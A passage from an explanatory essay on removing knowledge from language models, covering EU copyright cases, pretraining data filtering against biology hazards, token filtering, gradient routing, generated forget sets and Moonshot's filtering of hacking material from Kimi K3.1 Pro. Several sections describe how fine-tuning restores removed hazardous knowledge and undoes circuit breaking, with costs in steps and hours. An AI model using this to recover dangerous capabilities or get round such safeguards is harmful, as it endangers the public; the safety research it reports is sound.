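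The two approaches could produce different results for less famous works. In the Suno case, GEMA repeated a prompt up to 176 times to get a match, and the Munich judges accepted one match per work as proof of memorization. Few people would call that straightforward extraction. The blog post's objection also seems stronger in that case than for the first Harry Potter book.

The EU's Court of Justice has its first case on generative AI, but it may not decide whether a trained model is a copy. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the use of its news articles in Gemini. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on November 3, Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, considers the trained model separately from the copies that developers make before and during training. He calls the subject of training hypothetical in this case, because nothing suggests that Google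 trained Gemini on these articles, and he warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional. If the judges follow his advice, they will reject the questions about training as inadmissible, and whether a model is a copy will remain open at EU level. The judgment is expected within about six months, according to AFP's *IA* (2026).

Szpunar advised that the mining exception generally permits training. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two conditions: rights holders can opt out, and developers need lawful access to the works. Pirate sites don't provide lawful access. A publisher whose novels reached a model through a pirated collection could therefore have a claim whether or not the model memorized them.

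Szpunar's main advice concerns articles that a chatbot retrieves from the web to answer a question. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he would protect an article's form of expression but leave its facts free to use. An answer could infringe if it recognizably reuses so much of that expression that the reader no longer needs the original. As its example, Like Company gave a Gemini summary of a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, notes that the summary described a pool the article never mentioned, and that Szpunar doubted the summary met the test. The case concerns a special right for press publishers, not copyright in novels, so his remarks about facts don't settle how much of an invented plot a chatbot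 may retell.

### What would be left without the novels

Deleting one ebook of each novel would achieve little, as with any widely copied text. Deleting every complete copy and retraining should stop the model from reciting ordinary passages, but the first book's opening sentence and Dumbledore's best-known lines would remain on quotation sites.

If the books were removed, the model could still name Harry's friends and describe how the series ends. It might also retain minor details, because the fan wiki covers so many of them. It could write a passable imitation of the novels, since fan fiction supplies the characters, the setting and some of the style. A publisher who objects to these imitations would have to ask for the removal of other people's writing, most of which it doesn't own.

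Deleting Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* would probably remove less memorized text but more knowledge than deleting Rowling's seven Harry Potter books. The model could recite hardly any of *Sandman Slim* to begin with, so deletion would do little about copying. But far fewer pages discuss its plot, and the novel itself may be the model's only source for many of its scenes.

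## Safety goals that name biology or cyberattacks

A team that wants a model to know less about biological weapons must start from a description of that knowledge and search billions of documents for the ones that contain it. Some will be research papers, but others may be news reports or forum posts with one relevant paragraph. A publisher who wants the Harry Potter novels removed can simply supply the seven texts.

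If a model retrained without certain documents still has the knowledge they contained, a request to remove those documents has succeeded, but a safety goal of removing that knowledge has failed.

### From a topic to a list of documents

The team first has to define the topic, usually with a test. Much of the research uses WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote on biology, cybersecurity and other subjects. The biology questions cover dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, and serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for the most dangerous material.

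Next, the team classifies every document with a keyword list, a small trained model or both. The trained model scores each document, so the team must choose the score above which a document counts as on topic. The team can delete the on-topic documents before training, or train as usual and use them as a forget set afterwards. Then it tests the finished model on the target topic and on the subjects the model should still know.

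The threshold sets a trade-off between recall, the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches, and precision, the share of caught documents that are hazardous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports 98% recall and 44% precision for the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). If 1,000 of a million documents were hazardous, a filter with those rates would catch 980 and miss 20. It would remove about 2,227 documents in all, of which about 1,247 would be harmless.

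The filter's precision is lower for rarer topics. If only 100 of the million documents were hazardous and the filter's error rates stayed the same, it would catch 98 of them along with about 1,248 harmless ones, and its precision would drop to 7%. The 20 hazardous documents missed in the first example could also matter, since the trivia experiments suggest that models sometimes answer a question correctly when as few as ten training documents are relevant to it.

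### Filtering biology out of a model's training data

O'Brien and colleagues used a two-stage filter. A Llama model extracted key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Any training document containing at least two of these terms went to a classifier trained on about 198,000 labeled examples to separate hazardous biology from ordinary text. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so it used less than 1% of the computation that model training required.

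The strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two listed terms. This took out 8.42% of the documents in the main collection and 9.36% of those in a smaller, higher-quality collection for the end of training. A weaker version used the classifier on the smaller collection only, where it removed 4.96%. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, repeating a little of the remaining text to replace what they had deleted.

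Testing the models was difficult because some WMDP biology questions can be answered without any knowledge of biology. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a harder test that never shows the options together and instead compares the probability the model assigns to each answer.

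The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test and scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions. Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations on hazardous text, lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did. The filtered models did not do noticeably worse than the unfiltered model on tests of other academic subjects, everyday physical reasoning and reading. The unfiltered model's knowledge of biology was limited, because the researchers stopped scaling up training once it reached about 50% on the original biology questions.

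Filtering had its clearest advantage when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on text about the hazardous topics, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted better than the alternatives in nearly every test. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on them, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. This would be expected if circuit breaking hides knowledge that the model still has, while a filtered model has to learn it from the beginning.

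The 10,000 training steps took only about 17 hours on two powerful processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be the larger obstacle for an attacker, since the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make.

The filtered models could still use hazardous text that somebody gave them. They did well on 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That seems right for a single fact, but less so for a task that requires combining dozens of papers.

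They also added false statements about the topic to the training data, hoping to teach the models wrong answers. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the text made the models better at guessing what a correct answer to a biology question looks like.

### Deleting passages instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page. An article about a hydroponic farm may mention bacteria in one sentence. Deleting the article also removes everything it says about farming, but keeping it leaves that sentence in the training data, and a model can learn from many such sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that early GPT-2 models trained on English pages learned basic French from the occasional French phrase.

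Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to test for dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. A small classifier marked each medical token in the training data. One version of the method kept the marked tokens as context but did not train the model to predict them. The other replaced them with a placeholder.

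With placeholders in place of the filtered tokens, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Under the usual rule that the computation needed to train a model efficiently grows with the square of its size, a 7,000-fold reduction corresponds to a model with roughly 20 million weights. That is smaller than any model trained in the study, so the exact figure seems to rely on extrapolation. But the token-filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical exams and did only slightly worse in biology.

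Token filtering also made it easier to teach the models when to refuse. After training to decline medical questions, the model with placeholders declined them twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that, to refuse correctly, a token-filtered model only has to recognize words it never trained on. The token-filtered model was much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily give it separate rules for the two.

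Document filtering looks weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, which found it more than ten times as resistant to being undone as the best methods applied after training. Here, undoing it took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing the unlearning method RMU, while undoing the placeholder version took 13 times as many. Part of the difference between the two results may come from the topic, since far more pages mention medicine in passing than mention specialized virology.

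When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a few extra errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold so that the filter removed more text compensated for a poor classifier. This somewhat weakened performance on other subjects, though larger models were affected less. Rathi and Radford warn that this pattern could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

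### Giving a topic its own part of the model

Shilov and his colleagues tried to make classifier mistakes less harmful. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. This part consisted of 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which relate words in a text to one another. Articles labeled as biology could change only the reserved parts. For a random tenth of the other articles, the training program switched those parts off so the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

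This differs from filtering when a biology article is mislabeled. Once the reserved parts are good at biology, unlabeled biology text mostly changes those parts, because they already contribute most to predicting it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the general approach in *Gradient Routing* and likewise found that labeling a limited part of the data was enough to confine an ability to one region of a network.

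Shilov and colleagues measured the effect by trying to remove Spanish from a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After the removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. A filter that missed the same stories would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

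The biology experiment compared the method with two filters. The looser filter deleted only biology articles, and the stricter one also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At the same level of general performance, the model with the reserved parts was worse at biology than either filtered model, and it kept more knowledge of the neighboring subjects than the model with the stricter filter. Restoring the biology knowledge by retraining took 92 million tokens for both the model with the reserved parts and the one with the stricter filter, 85 million for the one with the looser filter, and 13 million for RMU.

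The method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance. Biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia text, probably far more than any dangerous topic would. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text.

The developer can erase these reserved weights before release, so they suit a model that anyone can download, unlike the removable neurons for single articles. The developer could also keep the full version for trusted users, such as biosecurity researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to models of up to 800 million weights, with an add-on module for each of four dual-use subjects.

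### Forget sets written from a topic's name

All of these methods must be in place before training. A developer with a finished model needs a forget set, and experts usually need a long time to make a good one. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, had a language model write one given only the topic's name.

The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini for ten subfields of the topic, then for 20 points about each subfield at each of four levels, from elementary school to doctorate, for a total of 800 points. The model wrote five short textbook chapters on each point, and the researchers kept the 20,000 longest sentences from these 4,000 chapters.

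For Harry Potter, one of their topics, they compared the generated textbook with excerpts from the novels. The table shows the results of unlearning with RMU on a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. The Harry Potter questions have four options, so random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Forget set | Harry Potter questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 75.6% | 75.3% |
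| Excerpts from the novels | 36.8% | 20.6% |
| Generated textbook | 26.2% | 73.3% |

The excerpts removed less knowledge of the story than the textbook sentences did, and they ruined the model's ability to do mathematics. This is probably because a page of a novel is mostly ordinary English, with characters walking into rooms and talking, so training a model to forget it disturbs much else the model has learned. The textbook sentences state facts about the series directly.

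This result gives publishers little reassurance, because the questions didn't test whether the model could still recite the books. The generated sentences describe the story but don't have to contain any of Rowling's passages. That isn't a drawback when the goal names a topic, and the experiment shows that a useful forget set doesn't have to include any document the model trained on.

Results for biology were mixed. With RMU on the same Llama model, a forget set made by experts lowered the score on the WMDP questions from 71.0% to 27.8%, while the generated textbook lowered it only to 49.2%. Relevant documents selected from two large public collections lowered it least, to 56.7%. On a Mistral model, the experts' set and the textbook each lowered the score to 30.9%. A generated textbook is also limited to what the model that writes it has learned and does not refuse to write, so it may omit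 the rarest and most dangerous details.

Unlearning after training can also be very easy to undo, as RMU was in the other experiments. It may be good enough for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers, where users can't retrain the model, but it is a poor safeguard for published weights.

### Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot faced this problem in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about three trillion weights that it planned to publish. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the text for an intermediate stage of training and in the tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and is rewarded for success. It removed the material from both and kept the general programming tasks.

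The company then compared the released model with a version whose training data kept the security material. Each task was to take control of a program with a known flaw, given its source code and a short hint, and each model had three attempts per task. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. K3, the predecessor, had solved 33.3%.

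The apparent size of the effect depends on the comparison. The share of unsolved tasks doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the chance of success on a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%. But the unfiltered version had gained 57.2 points over K3, and removing the security material eliminated only a sixth of that gain.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about security. That can't fully explain the result, because K3 itself solved only a third of the tasks. Most of the improvement evidently came from training that Moonshot kept, in which the model practiced reading unfamiliar code, tracing errors and working through long tasks. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skills whether the goal is to repair it or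 exploit it. The filter may also have missed some security material.

Like the biology models that were given an abstract in the prompt, Kimi was given the program's code, which supplied much of what a filter might have removed. This is fair, since real attackers often have the code too.

AsiaOne reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing weights that would push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, which is a more modest aim than making the model bad at hacking. Constantin notes that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so by this measure the released Kimi was not even the most capable open model.

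Government tests nevertheless show how far the Kimi models advanced within a few months. In a joint British and American assessment of cyberattack ability in July, K3 scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3.1 Pro later matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, on three simulated computer networks (Britain's AI Security Institute, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*). It was the first open-weight model to do so, although neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Anthropic has since built stronger models, so Moonshot may have kept to its aim and still released a very capable hacking tool to the public.

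### Hints scattered across documents

A filter that judges each document separately may also miss information that many harmless documents together imply but none of them states. The unlearning experiments on the Weasley family give a small example, in which facts about parents were enough to infer who was whose sibling.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether a model can make such inferences from its training data in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 further on statements giving the distances between various well-known cities and a city named only by a code number. Afterwards, the models could often identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, such as what country it is in, without working through the distances in their answers. In another experiment, models trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could write down its definition.

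The models sometimes failed, especially when they were small or the hidden pattern was complicated. The hints were also unusually convenient, because there were many of them, they all used the same code name, and the researchers concentrated them in a short burst of training. Evidence about a missing scientific detail would be scattered through billions of pages under different names.

Later work suggests that models struggle to connect facts this way unless they can write out their reasoning. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models pairs of invented facts, such as who a person's spouse is and where that spouse was born. When the two facts came from separate documents, the models did no better than chance at naming the spouse's birthplace directly. They could do it if they first wrote down who the spouse was. Current models routinely reason at length before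 they answer, so a filter that relies on models not connecting facts is less safe than it would have been a few years ago.

The token-filtering experiments hint at the same problem. When the model could read medical words as context but wasn't trained to predict them, restoring its medical knowledge took about a quarter as many tokens as when placeholders hid those words. It had apparently learned something about them from the surrounding text.

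### Rare details and general skill

O'Brien and colleagues argue that filtering works for precise knowledge because only a small share of documents teaches it. They contrast this with general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, for which other researchers found that filtering sometimes made models easier to manipulate. Their biology results support the claim about precise knowledge, as does the fact that many models do poorly on facts that few documents support. If a dangerous procedure depends on details that appear in a few hundred specialized papers, deleting those papers could make a model much less useful for carrying it out.

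Hacking fits this pattern less well. Some of it depends on specialized knowledge, which may account for the 9.5 points that Kimi lost, but most of it seems to draw on ordinary programming. Ruis and colleagues found something similar for mathematics problems. To remove the hacking skill that comes from ordinary programming, a developer would have to delete much of the training material on programming. The model would then be of little use to the people Moonshot hopes will use it to find and fix flaws in their own software.

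Biology also takes general skills, such as planning experiments, interpreting results and reading papers. WMDP tests what a model knows, so a model that fails it might still be good at these. Filtering therefore helps most against a would-be attacker who can't find the crucial details, and least against one who has the papers but not the training to use them.

For models that stay on the developer's servers, Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered version and vetted users a version with the full knowledge. The developer could make the full version at fairly low cost by training the filtered one further on the missing text, rather than starting from scratch. The same step would be expensive for an attacker, but only while the full version's weights stay private.
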